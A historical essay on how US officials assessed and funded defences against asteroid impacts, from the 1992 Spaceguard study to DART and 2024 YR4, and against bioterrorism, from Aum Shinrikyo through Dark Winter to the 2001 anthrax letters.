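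Morrison led the first study, published in early 1992 as NASA's *The Spaceguard Survey*. It estimated that at the existing rate of discovery, astronomers would need more than a century to find nearly all the large asteroids that cross the Earth's orbit. Morrison's group proposed six telescopes with 2.5-metre mirrors, which would cost about $50 million to build and $10 million a year to run. Within two decades, the telescopes would find more than 90 percent of the threatening asteroids wider than one kilometre.

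### The risk calculation

The group focused on large asteroids because of a calculation in *The Impact Hazard* (Morrison, Chapman and Slovic, 1993). The calculation starts with how often large objects hit. Craters on the Moon last for billions of years because there is no weather to wear them away, and geologists could date the surface from rocks that the Apollo astronauts brought back. Dividing the number of craters by the age of the surface gives an average impact rate, which astronomers can check against the number of asteroids now crossing the Earth's orbit.

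The main way an asteroid impact could harm the whole world, and not just one region, is by throwing enough dust into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet and make harvests fail. Morrison and colleagues put the threshold for this at an explosion of 500,000 megatons, which would take a stony asteroid a little over 1.5 kilometres wide. The crater record suggests that impacts at least this large happen about once every 500,000 years.

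Finally, they assumed that such an impact would kill 1.5 billion people, slightly more than a quarter of everyone then alive. Spread over 500,000 years, that is an average of 3,000 deaths a year. For any one person, the yearly risk is

1/500,000 × 1/4 = 1/2,000,000.

Over a 70-year lifetime, this comes to about 1 in 29,000. After adding giant waves from smaller ocean impacts, Morrison and colleagues put the lifetime risk at about 1 in 20,000. Chapman and Morrison published a similar analysis in *Nature* in early 1994, using a threshold of 1.5 kilometres. *Beware bolts from the blue*, Ball's newspaper report on the analysis, told readers they were as likely to die from an impact as in an aeroplane crash.

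The frequency of large impacts is known fairly well, but the number of people they would kill is much less certain. The impact rate rests on physical evidence, while the death toll is partly a matter of definition, because Morrison and colleagues defined a global catastrophe as an impact that kills more than a quarter of humanity and then asked how large it would have to be. They thought the true threshold could be ten times lower or higher in energy, which puts the lifetime risk anywhere from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 100,000. They also admitted that they did not know how well societies would hold up after a year without harvests.

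Its most useful result is a comparison between impacts of different sizes. In 1908 an object exploded over Tunguska in Siberia with the force of 10 to 20 megatons and flattened a huge area of forest. An explosion of that size over a random spot on land would kill about 14,000 people on average, but it happens only every few centuries, which averages out to tens of deaths a year. An impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs might kill the entire world population, rounded to 5 billion, but it happens only once in 100 million years, which averages out to 50 deaths a year. Impacts just above the threshold for global catastrophe account for most of the risk, so it made sense to look for asteroids of that size first.

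Sagan and Ostro (1994), in *Long-Range Consequences of Interplanetary Collisions*, used the same figure of 3,000 deaths a year to question how much attention the threat deserved. Tobacco was killing about 3 million people a year, so a critic could reasonably prefer to spend the money on reducing smoking. One answer is that the end of civilisation is a different kind of loss from the same number of scattered deaths. But Sagan and Ostro pointed out that anyone who gives this answer must also consider other unlikely disasters on that scale, such as an airborne form of HIV or the release of a biological weapon. They asked whether anyone had systematically tried to list these dangers and show that asteroids were the worst.

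### How finding asteroids lowers the risk

Telescope searches lower the estimated risk of an impact by showing which asteroids will miss. Before a search, the estimate includes every large asteroid that might exist. Once astronomers have found one and worked out its orbit, they can usually rule out a collision for the next century, which leaves only the undiscovered ones in the estimate. If a discovered asteroid is on a collision course, there will probably be decades to respond.

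If comets cause a quarter of the 3,000 deaths a year, which is about the largest share that Sagan and Ostro thought likely, asteroids cause the other 2,250. If astronomers then find 90 percent of the large asteroids and none of those will hit Earth, the asteroid share falls to 225. Comets from the outer solar system still account for 750, because they may appear only months before they arrive. The total falls to 975 deaths a year, and each person's yearly risk falls from 1 in 2 million to about 1 in 6 million.

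The search also showed that there were fewer large asteroids than astronomers had thought. Sagan and Ostro used a figure of 2,000 at least a kilometre wide. David Rabinowitz and his colleagues later cut the number to between 500 and 1,000, according to a Yale news release, and gave each a 0.5 percent chance of hitting the Earth in the next million years. That implies one impact every 200,000 to 400,000 years, compared with Chapman's estimate of one every 100,000. If asteroids above the catastrophe threshold are also half as common as Chapman and Morrison assumed, a global catastrophe happens about once in a million years. The Planetary Society's *Sizing Up the Threat from Near-Earth Objects (NEOs)* uses that interval, which gives a yearly risk of 1 in 4 million before counting any benefit from the search.

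### The giggle factor and the bomb designers

People still laughed at the threat despite these calculations, a problem Chapman and others called the "giggle factor". When Vice President Dan Quayle expressed concern about impacts in a speech to aerospace engineers, columnists mocked him, and he reportedly became angry with the aide who had arranged the speech.

The second study that Congress had requested made matters worse. In January 1992 NASA held a workshop on deflection at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico. Morrison (2003), who was there, recalls that the meeting opened with a paper by Lowell Wood, a weapons scientist and protégé of Edward Teller, a chief designer of the hydrogen bomb. Wood and his co-authors claimed that any asteroid wider than 4 metres would get through the atmosphere and explode on impact, and that these impacts killed hundreds of people a year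 on average. The astronomers were baffled, because nobody had noticed any such deaths. Stony objects narrower than about 50 metres usually break up too high to do serious damage. Even so, most of the weapons scientists presented ways to shoot down 4-metre rocks at the last moment. Some astronomers wondered whether it was a coincidence that these rocks were about the size of a nuclear missile. Teller suggested building a bomb a million times more powerful than any yet built.

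The organisers kept reporters out, which made the reporters more suspicious. The Cold War had just ended, and the *Wall Street Journal* joked in a headline that killer asteroids were coming for the money the country had hoped to save on defence. People had some reason to laugh, but the astronomers' much more modest plan suffered too. NASA sent Congress short, watered-down reports on both studies in 1993, printed few copies and issued no press releases. It had reportedly set aside about $1.5 million for searches, but that shrank to less than $500,000.

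Ridicule was only part of the reason NASA was reluctant to search for asteroids. Wesley Huntress, who ran the agency's space science, saw the search as competition for the basic research he preferred. NASA was the obvious agency to handle the threat, but its staff were scientists and engineers, and looking for dangerous asteroids was closer to civil defence than to science.

Sagan and Ostro made the best argument against building a deflection system early. They put the odds against finding an asteroid on course for a global catastrophe in the twenty-first century at 5,000 to 1. Since a survey would probably give decades of warning, a government could wait for a real threat and lose almost nothing. But anyone who can push an asteroid away from the Earth can also push one towards it, which is harder but not vastly so. They calculated that explosions totalling 60 megatons could steer one known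 asteroid, 1991 OA, into the Earth in 2070. With nearly all the large asteroids catalogued, an attacker might need only a few years to find a suitable one and send it towards the Earth. They thought a Hitler or a religious fanatic with this ability was probably a greater danger than a natural impact.

Their case is strong for large asteroids and weaker for objects detected at short notice. They accepted that comets might leave only months to respond, but thought a defence against them would cost too much and create even worse risks. They also had to compare the calculated frequency of impacts with a guess about the frequency of human malice.

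Teller wanted to practise using nuclear explosives on real asteroids. He argued that engineers needed the experience, and that governments would take longer to agree on using nuclear weapons in space than engineers would take to learn how to do it. At a 1993 conference in Erice, Sicily, the participants finally agreed on a statement that "many of us" believed building and testing could wait for a specific threat, though Morrison notes that "many" meant almost everyone except Teller.

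### From Jupiter to the 2005 mandate

In July 1994 astronomers around the world watched fragments of the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9, discovered only the year before, hit Jupiter. The collision left dark marks as large as the Earth, which amateurs could see from their gardens. It barely changed the calculated risk to the Earth, because Jupiter is hit at least a thousand times as often, but it was the first large impact on a planet that anyone had seen.

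Before the last fragment had hit, Congress asked NASA for a plan to find the most dangerous asteroids. Shoemaker also chaired the committee that wrote this plan, and he was again overcommitted. Its report arrived in 1995, almost a year late. It proposed a cheaper survey that would find two thirds of the threatening objects in ten years for about $60 million. By then the public had lost interest, another party controlled Congress, and Dawson had left. NASA forwarded the report but recommended against starting the survey because money was tight, and Congress held no hearings on the report.

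Interest returned in March 1998, when astronomers announced that 1997 XF11, an asteroid about a mile wide, had a small chance of hitting the Earth in 2028. They withdrew the warning the next day. Two Hollywood films about impacts, *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, came out that summer, and at a hearing in May members of both parties criticised NASA for neglecting the subject. NASA started a programme that year to find 90 percent of near-Earth asteroids wider than one kilometre within ten years. *NASA's Near-Earth Object (NEO) Observations Program* (Landis, Johnson and Fast) credits Congress with setting this goal in 1998. In October 1998, Chapman described it as part of NASA's own strategic plan and traced it to a managers' meeting in 1997. If he is right, the false alarm strengthened a decision that NASA had already partly made.

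Nobody built the six-telescope network. Astronomers adapted older, little-used telescopes instead and reached the goal at the end of 2010, about two years late.

In 2005 Congress set NASA a harder target. The George E. Brown, Jr. Near-Earth Object Survey Act required it to find 90 percent of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres wide by 2020. An asteroid that size could destroy a large city or region but not civilisation. Dana Rohrabacher, the Californian congressman behind the act, had proposed an extra $20 million in both 2005 and 2006, according to Astronomy's *Avoiding impacts*, but the act provided no money. For the next five years NASA spent less than $4 million a year on the search. *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%* (Dreier, 2019) notes that this was less than NASA headquarters' employee travel budget.

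### What drove the money

Casey Dreier works for the Planetary Society, an American membership group that campaigns for space exploration. The group summed up the history in The Planetary Society's *How Planetary Defense Grew More Than 4000% in 15 Years* with the finding that "external events drive policy" while "internal events drive funding". The main steps were these:

| Years | Outside event | Official decision | Money |
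|---|---|---|---|
| 1989–93 | Asclepius passes the Earth | House committee orders two studies | under $0.5 million in new search funds |
| 1994–95 | comet hits Jupiter | Congress requests a survey plan | NASA advises against starting |
| 1998 | false alarm over 1997 XF11 | NASA begins its one-kilometre survey | recent spending of $1.4–1.8 million a year |
| 2004–05 | astronomers briefly think the asteroid Apophis might hit in 2029 | Congress orders the 140-metre survey | under $4 million a year |
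| 2010 | none | White House plans to send astronauts to an asteroid | yearly request rises from $3.8 million to $20.8 million |
| 2013 | explosion over Chelyabinsk | United Nations sets up a warning network | yearly request rises from $20.5 million to $40.5 million |
| 2016–19 | none | NASA opens an office and builds a test spacecraft | yearly spending rises from $50 million to $157 million |

The timing of events in 2013 is the best evidence for the second half of the finding. On 15 February, an asteroid about 20 metres wide exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk with some 30 times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb. It injured about 1,600 people and came mostly without warning, because it approached from the direction of the Sun. Dreier found that the White House had settled on the $40 million request before the explosion, so the explosion does not explain why the budget in the table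 doubled. NASA wanted to bring a small asteroid into orbit around the Moon for astronauts to visit, and needed to find a suitable one. The increase proposed in 2010 also followed a plan to send people to an asteroid. Both times, NASA justified the search partly as a way to find destinations.

Chelyabinsk may still have helped secure that money, since Congress voted on it after the explosion. Congress granted the request in full, but it had also done so in each of the previous two years.

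The growth after 2016 fits the Society's finding less well. Congress began funding the Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART), a spacecraft that would crash into an asteroid, before NASA formally asked for it. It gave the programme $10 million more than the White House requested for fiscal 2017 and $26 million more for 2018. Dreier thinks this was probably because the Maryland laboratory managing DART was about to run out of planetary missions. The laboratory's situation was neither an outside event nor a development inside NASA. More accurately, the money came when asteroids were useful to people at NASA or in Congress who had other programmes to support.

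The first half of the finding also needs some caution, because asteroids pass the Earth so often that almost any law will have come shortly after one. Asclepius drew attention because of a mistaken press release, and it led to legislation because the aerospace engineers' society went to Congress, where Dawson turned the society's proposals into instructions to NASA. Outside events probably helped bring about the laws, but only when advocates were ready to use them.

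The unfunded laws also had some use. The 2005 mandate gave NASA a target it was clearly going to miss, and in 2010 a panel of the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, worked out what meeting it would cost. According to Spaceflight Now, the panel found that $10 million a year would make little difference, $50 million would pay for a proper search from the ground, and $250 million would pay for a spacecraft. Dreier says the panel's report helped lay the foundation for the funding increases that followed.

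### Lindley Johnson and the office of 2016

The Planetary Society also concluded that results depended on individual initiative, and the clearest example is Lindley Johnson. Smithsonian magazine's *Defenders of the Planet* describes how Johnson, then a US Air Force major, wrote a paper in early 1994 on changing the path of an asteroid. Colleagues were sceptical until the comet hit Jupiter, which he says "made [believers] out of a lot of folks". He pressed the Air Force to lend its satellite-tracking telescopes to the search, and moved to NASA in 2003. When Jim Green, who calls Johnson his teacher, took over the agency's planetary science division in 2006, Johnson was its only senior manager working on near-Earth objects.

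Green gives Johnson most of the credit for the increase in funding, while Dreier gives more to the astronaut programme. Both accounts can be true if Johnson had plans ready when the astronaut programme provided a reason to fund them. But planetary defence is fragile when it depends on one person's initiative. Shoemaker did as much as anyone to reveal the danger, and his crowded schedule helped to stall the effort twice.

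Green's deputy, David Schurr, saw the same weakness when he arrived in 2013. Johnson was then also managing an unrelated series of space missions. Schurr relieved him of those missions and proposed giving him a staff, explaining, "I can't have this vested all in one person." The programme was by then spending $20 million a year and needed more formal management. In January 2016 NASA established the Planetary Defense Coordination Office under Johnson, with six programme officers, most of them part-time. NASA's official history, *A History of Near-Earth Objects Research* (Conway, Yeomans and Rosenburg, 2022), notes in its introduction that this followed the Chelyabinsk explosion. Schurr's account suggests that the programme had grown too large for one person to manage, though the explosion may also have helped.

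The office tracks dangerous asteroids, issues warnings and coordinates the government's planning for an impact. By the time *Smithsonian* profiled it, the office had also held three exercises with FEMA, the federal disaster agency. Asteroid impact thus had a responsible office, exercises and a regular budget, which was more than it had in 2006, when the fifteen American disaster scenarios did not include it.

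### DART and the alarm over 2024 YR4

On 26 September 2022 the DART spacecraft hit Dimorphos, a body about 160 metres wide that orbits a larger asteroid. Neither threatened the Earth. Astronomers chose the pair because they could measure the impact's effect by timing Dimorphos's orbit. Planners had expected the orbital period to change by a fraction of one percent, but according to NASA's *Planetary Defense Coordination Office*, it changed by 33 minutes.

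DART provided the first direct evidence that people can divert an asteroid without a nuclear weapon, by crashing a spacecraft into it. Sagan and Ostro had set aside such collisions and other non-nuclear methods as too weak or too far in the future, but they also warned that any deflection method could be misused. One test does not show how other asteroids would respond, since some are solid rock or metal and others are loose piles of rubble. A real mission would also need years of warning, because a small push works only if the asteroid has time to drift off course. NASA does not keep a spacecraft ready to launch.

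The warning system was itself tested in early 2025. On 27 December 2024 a NASA-funded network of telescopes spotted 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 metres wide. Astronomers soon found that it might hit the Earth in 2032 and explode with a force of about 7.4 megatons. By mid-February they put the chance of impact at 3.1 percent. Zaleski (2025), in *Inside NASA's Mission to Defend Earth From Deadly Asteroids*, reports that by the standards of planetary defence this made it the most dangerous asteroid ever discovered. The places it might hit included Bogotá, Lagos and Mumbai. After more observations the chance of impact fell almost to zero.

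A rise followed by a collapse is normal for these estimates and does not mean that astronomers made a mistake. They know only a range of places where an asteroid might be on a future date. Suppose that range is a line 1.27 million kilometres long, with the Earth, about 12,700 kilometres wide, somewhere on it. If every point on the line is equally likely, the chance of a collision is 1 percent. Better observations might shorten the line to 410,000 kilometres with the Earth still on it, which raises the chance to 3.1 percent even though the asteroid has not changed course. If further observations shorten the line so that it no longer touches the Earth, the chance drops to zero.

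NASA notifies the White House, Congress and other agencies when an object has at least a 1 percent chance of hitting Earth within 50 years. About 99 in 100 objects at that threshold will miss Earth. Johnson defends the threshold by arguing that waiting for certainty would leave too little time to prepare. British planners assess natural hazards over only five years, so in early 2025 they would not have counted a possible impact in 2032.

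The episode tested detection and communication, but the asteroid turned out to be harmless before anyone had to decide whether to launch a mission. At 60 metres, 2024 YR4 was less than half the minimum size Congress set for NASA's search in 2005, so even a finished survey might have missed it. Chelyabinsk had exposed a similar gap in the risk calculation, which treated such small objects as almost harmless because it counted only deaths.

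### An unfinished survey

By December 2025 astronomers had found more than 39,000 near-Earth objects, according to Zaleski. NASA estimated that about 50 objects wider than one kilometre were still undiscovered, along with 14,000 wider than 140 metres. The search for the largest asteroids is therefore nearly complete, and most of the remaining risk of a global catastrophe from space probably comes from comets. But the survey of objects wider than 140 metres, which Congress wanted by 2020, is less than half finished.

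Progress in finding near-Earth asteroids is hard to measure because estimates of their total number keep changing. One study in the National Space Society's *Planetary Defense Library* put the total number wider than 140 metres at about 13,200, fewer than NASA now thinks are still undiscovered.

NASA's main hope of catching up is NEO Surveyor, a space telescope that would detect asteroids by their heat, including dark ones that reflect little sunlight. Landis and colleagues gave its launch date as 2027 and expected it to complete the survey within a decade, with help from large telescopes on the ground. NASA would then reach the target as much as 17 years late. The project has been under way for nearly 20 years. Ahead of a House hearing on the delays, Payload's *Congress Examines NASA's Planetary Protection Duty* (2025) reported that the Trump administration's proposed cuts to NASA science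 could also threaten planetary defence. Even at $157 million in 2019, the planetary defence programme took only about 0.7 percent of NASA's budget.

### Who would order a deflection?

In 2008 Congress told the White House to recommend an agency to protect the country from an approaching asteroid and carry out a deflection. Successive administrations have failed to do so, according to *Clarifying the Planetary Defense Mission* from the American Foreign Policy Council, a policy institute with its own views on how the mission should work. NASA's description of its planetary defense office supports part of the complaint. The description covers finding asteroids, warning people and studying deflection, but gives no one authority to order a launch. NASA has the only tested deflection method, and the military controls the nuclear weapons that a very large asteroid or a short warning might require.

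The law is also unsettled. Chapman describes two legal studies from the late 1990s. One concluded that testing defences in space would probably break several treaties, although self-defence might excuse using them in an emergency. The other found that existing law allowed all the likely parts of a defence.

Two international groups endorsed by a United Nations committee coordinate warnings and mission planning. But a deflection attempt too weak to make an asteroid miss Earth could move the impact from one country to another, and the second country might reasonably object. The possible impact points of the asteroid 2024 YR4, for example, lay along a corridor across several continents.

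Teller did not want governments to decide in advance how to choose. In his speech at Los Alamos he said the decision would then "be made by bureaucrats", and he trusted the people more. Waiting to decide might work with decades of warning. With only a few years, engineers would have to start building a spacecraft while governments were still arguing about who could launch it.

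## Engineered pandemics: a threat inferred from capability and intent

People who feared a biological attack could not estimate its likelihood from past events, as asteroid researchers could by counting craters, or stage a demonstration, as the NSA could by breaking into the Pentagon's own computers. They had to infer the danger from what weapons scientists could do and what terrorists wanted to do. In the 1990s, the evidence of capability came from the Soviet Union, which had made biological weapons on a huge scale, and the evidence of intent came from Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that had tried to use them on civilians. No known group had both the cult's intentions and the Soviet Union's skill.

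American officials made biological terrorism a priority between 1995 and 2001. From 2001 they also came to see deliberately altered pathogens as a danger, even when ordinary researchers did the altering. The two concerns overlap less than they seem to, because anthrax, the agent officials discussed most in the 1990s, does not spread from person to person. An anthrax attack could kill many people but could not start a pandemic.

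### Soviet defectors and Aum Shinrikyo

Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of a Soviet research institute, defected to Britain in 1989. Kanatjan Alibekov followed him to the West in 1992 and took the name Ken Alibek. He had been deputy director of Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories that hid much of the Soviet biological weapons programme. The programme broke the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, in which the Soviet Union had promised to give up such weapons.

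The defectors showed what a superpower could do with many large institutes and years of work, but a terrorist group would need help to come close. Leitenberg (2005), in *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat*, found that American intelligence knew of no Soviet weapons scientists who had gone to North Korea or Iraq. Ten to twelve Russian researchers had moved to Iran, mostly from academic institutes outside the weapons programme.

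The evidence about intent came from Aum Shinrikyo, a cult whose members released the nerve gas sarin on the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995, killing 12 people and making about a thousand ill. Investigators then learned that the cult had also tried to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin, a bacterial poison. It had about $1 billion in assets and some 20 scientists with graduate degrees. Paul Pillar, a senior CIA counterterrorism analyst, later recalled that official interest in chemical and biological terrorism "just ballooned after the attack".

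Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel Prize-winning geneticist who advised the Pentagon, thought the cult had broken a taboo and that others would follow. Leitenberg drew the opposite lesson, pointing out that the cult's biological attacks had all failed despite almost unlimited money, which suggested that such weapons were hard to make. He told a conference in 1999 that journalists and officials had repeated false claims about the cult's biological work for three to four years without anyone challenging them. He found no factual basis for some press reports that credited the cult with genetic engineering. In his 2005 monograph he added that the cult never obtained a virulent strain of the organisms it wanted and apparently could not work properly with the strains it had.

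Leitenberg's argument about capability was stronger, since a group's failure is poor evidence that the task is easy. But Lederberg was right that the cult's intent mattered. Many terrorism experts had assumed that terrorists wanted publicity more than deaths, but the cult was rich and had spent years trying to cause mass casualties.

### Lederberg and his allies

Lederberg had been warning about biological attacks on civilians long before the cult existed. In 1990, as war with Iraq approached, he asked the White House what would happen if Iraq used germ weapons on American cities. Officials stored some antibiotics in Washington. In 1993 he told the Pentagon that "no agency has done any serious planning" for such an attack.

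In *Terrorists and biological weapons*, the historian of science Wright (2006) identifies three early allies inside the Clinton administration: Frank Young, who ran emergency preparedness at the Public Health Service; Richard Danzig, a senior Navy official; and Richard Clarke, who handled terrorism on the White House staff. In November 1993 Young held an exercise simulating an anthrax attack on a city's subway. He concluded that civilian defences were "woefully inadequate", but the administration did nothing. Unlike the NSA's Eligible Receiver four years later, his exercise only imagined the attack, so it tested the response but not whether anyone could carry the attack out.

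After the Tokyo attack, these officials found a more willing audience. In June 1995 President Clinton signed a secret counterterrorism directive that Clarke and his staff had drafted. It made the Public Health Service responsible for the medical response to a major attack. Clarke also added a clause saying there was "no higher priority" than keeping nuclear, biological and chemical weapons from terrorists. Nobody objected, although some officials found the wording odd, since terrorists mostly used guns and bombs.

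The next month Young brought together about 400 officials to discuss the cult. William Patrick, who had developed biological weapons for the United States before President Nixon ended that programme in 1969, told them that the question was not whether terrorists would use such weapons "but when and where". Others repeated versions of this line for years. It was hard to argue with because it gave no date, and it turned attention from how likely an attack was to how badly prepared the country was.

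Congress was slower to accept the idea. John Sopko, an aide to Senator Sam Nunn, recalled that "we could hardly get a dime for domestic preparedness". In 1996 Congress approved $42.6 million for it, of which $6.6 million went to the Public Health Service for local medical teams.

### *The Cobra Event* and the president

In late 1997 the journalist Richard Preston published *The Cobra Event*, a novel in which a scientist attacks New York with an engineered virus. Danzig had introduced Preston to people in government and suggested changes to the book, and Patrick and Young had also advised Preston. Craig Venter, a leading gene-sequencing scientist, recommended the novel to Clinton that December. Clinton read it and asked officials for their opinions. John Hamre, a senior Pentagon official, told him the plot was "theoretically plausible".

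In *Interview With Judith Miller and William J. Broad*, Clinton (1999) said Preston's novel was interesting "especially when he said what his sources were", because they seemed credible. But some of the people who helped Preston had spent years trying to persuade the government, so the novel repeated their opinion to Clinton and did not independently confirm it. Willis Ware's warning about computers had reached Reagan through *WarGames* in much the same way.

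Besides *The Cobra Event*, Clinton gave as reasons for concern the Tokyo attack, the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, the size of the Soviet programme and his talks with scientists. The novel seems to have made him ask more questions about a danger he already took seriously.

Salon (1997) raised the possibility that American intelligence had used Preston to build support for attacking Iraq. Preston had just written in the *New York Times* that the American government and the United Nations had evidence that Iraq possessed genetically engineered germs. Wright's history confirms that officials helped him with the novel but contains no evidence that intelligence agencies planted the claim about Iraq. After the invasion of 2003, American inspectors found no biological weapons there.

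Clarke wanted other departments to spend more on the threat. Sandy Berger, the national security adviser, warned him that the departments would divert the money to their own projects unless he frightened the cabinet first. In March 1998 Clarke gathered about forty senior officials, including cabinet members, for an exercise in which a fictional hybrid virus spread through California and the Southwest. William Haseltine, the head of a genetics company, had invented the virus for the exercise. The officials soon discovered that they did not know who would impose a quarantine or how. They did not discuss whether anyone could make such a virus or whether terrorists could get it.

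On 10 April Clinton met seven outside experts, most of whom Lederberg, Young and Venter had helped to choose. Six stressed how vulnerable the country was. The seventh, the biologist Barbara Rosenberg, argued for strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention with inspections. Afterwards Young proposed spending about $100 million a year, and Lederberg insisted on at least five times as much. The group asked for almost $2 billion over five years, including $420 million for a national stockpile of vaccines and antibiotics.

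Some of the experts had a financial interest in this advice. Thomas Monath's company was seeking work on a smallpox vaccine, and Venter urged the government to fund gene sequencing, his own speciality. Lederberg and Young later joined the scientific board of a company that won a contract for anthrax treatment. These interests were a good reason to want a second opinion, which Clinton did not get at the meeting. But they do not explain Lederberg's view, since he had made the same argument for years before that company existed.

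In May 1998 Clinton signed another directive, which gave the health department and FEMA joint responsibility for dealing with the consequences of an attack. It also made Clarke national coordinator for counterterrorism. The health department's budget for biological terrorism rose from $15.9 million in fiscal 1998 to $173.1 million in 1999 and $278 million in 2000.

In *Remarks at the National Academy of Sciences* the following January, Clinton (1999) thanked Lederberg for bringing the experts to see him. He joked that he now had "experts to cite" and "nobody thought I was just reading too many novels late at night". The joke suggests that embarrassment had been an obstacle even for a president. Steven Simon, who worked for Clarke, believed Clinton had made up his mind before the meeting, in which case the experts mainly made his view respectable.

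In the same speech, Clinton said he would ask Congress for $10 billion to fight terrorism, including nearly $1.4 billion for defence against chemical and biological attack. He also warned people not to expect every plot in a novel to come true the next day. Clarke told reporters at the White House's *Press Briefing by Attorney General Janet Reno, Secretary of H.H.S. Donna Shalala* (1999) that the government knew of no imminent attack. Clinton had said in the interview that Americans probably shouldn't be too worried in the near term, but he thought it "highly likely" that some group would use or threaten to use a chemical or biological weapon within a few years.

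### The dissent

Wright mainly argues that officials linked terrorists to biological weapons while well-informed people, including some inside the administration, were disputing the connection. Most of the dissenters studied terrorism, and they looked at what terrorists had actually done. Seth Carus, a specialist in biological weapons, had examined 269 alleged cases involving biological agents in the twentieth century. He could substantiate terrorist interest in only 27 of them, and the group had used an agent or tried to in just five. Only one of those five attacks was known to have hurt anyone. In that attack, in 1984, a religious cult in Oregon called the Rajneeshees contaminated restaurant salad bars with salmonella, but nobody died.

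Brian Jenkins of RAND argued that a society has endless weaknesses, so a list of them cannot show which attacks to expect. He also thought people tended to imagine a worst case and then treat it as an imminent danger. Pillar accepted that a biological attack was possible but worried that preparing for it would displace other priorities. He recalled that government terrorism exercises almost always featured chemical or biological weapons, even though al-Qaeda was killing people with bombs.

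GAO found that the health department had consulted only health and medical people when working out what it needed. In 1999 GAO reported that nobody had thoroughly assessed the threat to justify the funding increases, although officials had already rehearsed responses to it and assigned responsibility for it.

Wright gives several reasons why the advocates won anyway. Lederberg had great authority and few scientific rivals in Washington. Officials believed that hostile states such as Iraq might arm terrorists, which seemed to answer the objection that terrorists could not make the weapons themselves. Journalists mostly ignored the sceptics. Politicians knew the public would blame them for ignoring a warning that came true, but hardly anyone would blame them for spending too much. Lederberg also argued that money for disease surveillance and new drugs would help against natural epidemics even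 if no attack came.

Her history is convincing about how officials reached their decision. It is less convincing as an argument against preparing at all, which most of the dissenters did not make. A short list of past attacks cannot rule out a new kind of attack. Jenkins had also argued that terrorists usually avoid mass killing because it alienates their supporters, and the attacks of 11 September 2001 weakened that argument. But the hijackers used aeroplanes, which supported the dissenters' view that terrorists would find simpler ways to kill many people.

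The warnings may also have added to the danger. In late 2001 a reporter in Kabul obtained an al-Qaeda computer containing an April 1999 letter about biological and chemical weapons. In it, Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, wrote that "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention". Al-Qaeda's later programme failed, but the letter shows that publicity intended to win support for defence can also draw enemies' attention to the weapons.

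### Dark Winter

On 22 and 23 June 2001, the Johns Hopkins biodefence centre and three partner organisations held Dark Winter, a tabletop exercise at Andrews Air Force Base. Former officials played members of the National Security Council, with former senator Sam Nunn as president. In the scenario, terrorists infected about 3,000 people with smallpox in three states, and the government had only 12 million doses of vaccine. Two weeks into the scenario, there were 16,000 cases in 25 states. The players learned that without effective control there could be 3 million cases and a million deaths.

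These totals depended on an assumption that each patient would infect ten others. Leitenberg objected that the historical average for smallpox was three. The difference compounds with every generation of the disease. If 3,000 people catch it in the attack, the third generation after them contains 3,000 × R³ people, where R is the number each patient infects. That is 3 million people if R is 10 and 81,000 if R is 3.

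The designers replied, reasonably, that past outbreaks could understate how fast smallpox would now spread, because the country had stopped routine vaccination in the early 1970s and few Americans still had immunity. Raymond Gani and Steve Leach, who analysed historical outbreaks in *Nature* later in 2001, estimated that each patient would infect between about 3.5 and 6 others in a population without immunity. Even at 5, the third generation of infections would contain 375,000 people. Dark Winter therefore probably exaggerated the speed of the epidemic, but a more realistic rate would still have overwhelmed the 2001 health system. When some of the same people ran another smallpox exercise in 2005, they assumed that each of the first patients would infect three people, and that each of those people would infect an average of only 0.25 others.

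Leitenberg also objected that such exercises skipped the hardest part of an attack, which was obtaining smallpox and turning it into a weapon. He thought this was far beyond any known terrorist group. An exercise on hospitals and quarantine does not need to explain where the disease came from, but its audience may think it has shown that an attack is likely.

Leitenberg also found that advocates had misused a real experiment. The creators of the 2005 exercise defended it by citing a secret Pentagon project as proof that about four people, only one with any training in biology, could secretly make a harmless substitute for anthrax. By his account, the team had eight to ten people, many with advanced degrees, and four or five weapons specialists checked their work. The Pentagon had arranged for the team to succeed because it wanted to find out whether its sensors could detect such a site.

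### The anthrax letters and the money that followed

In September and October 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax to news organisations and two senators. Twenty-two people fell ill and five died. Coming just after the attacks on New York and Washington, the letters seemed to confirm what the advocates had been saying. Congress had already accepted biological terrorism as a priority, and the letters led to far more funding for it.

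According to the foreword to Leitenberg's monograph, Congress appropriated almost $30 billion within four years "in the absence of virtually any threat analysis". In November 2001 the government ordered 155 million more doses of smallpox vaccine. President Bush proposed Project BioShield in 2003, and Congress passed it the next year with $5.6 billion to spend over ten years. The project guaranteed companies a buyer for vaccines and drugs that nobody would otherwise want. Clinton had said in 1999 that there was no market for such products and that there never would be if the policy worked.

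Money did not always lead to protection. BioShield's first large contract, worth $877.5 million, went to a small company, VaxGen, for a new anthrax vaccine. VaxGen missed its deadlines, and the government cancelled the contract in 2006 without receiving a dose. A plan to vaccinate about half a million health workers against smallpox reached fewer than 40,000, partly because the vaccine had known side effects and many workers doubted an attack was coming.

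Scientists also began to question Lederberg's promise that biodefence would help against ordinary disease. In 2005, 758 microbiologists complained to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, that it favoured a few germs of military interest over more common ones. Leitenberg compared the NIH's planned $1.76 billion for biodefence research in fiscal 2006 with its $120 million for influenza, which was then killing about 36,000 Americans a year.

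The government did not formally assess the risk until 2006, more than ten years after Clinton's first directive. A National Research Council committee reviewed the assessment in 2008 and advised officials not to rely on its results. The committee objected, among other things, that the method assigned fixed probabilities to terrorists' choices, although terrorists can change their plans when they see what a government has defended.

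#### Who sent the letters?

Leitenberg had warned that nobody could judge the significance of the anthrax letters without knowing who sent them. Apart from the 1984 salad-bar attack, the letters were the only case in which someone outside a government weapons programme seemed to have successfully made and used a biological agent. He wrote that if the sender turned out to be an insider in America's biodefence programme, the case would reveal little about foreign terrorists.

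In 2008 the FBI concluded that the culprit was Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at the Army's biodefence laboratory in Maryland. He had killed himself shortly before prosecutors planned to charge him, so the case never went to trial. A National Academy of Sciences committee found in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from, although the FBI also relied on other evidence, such as Ivins's late-night hours in the laboratory.

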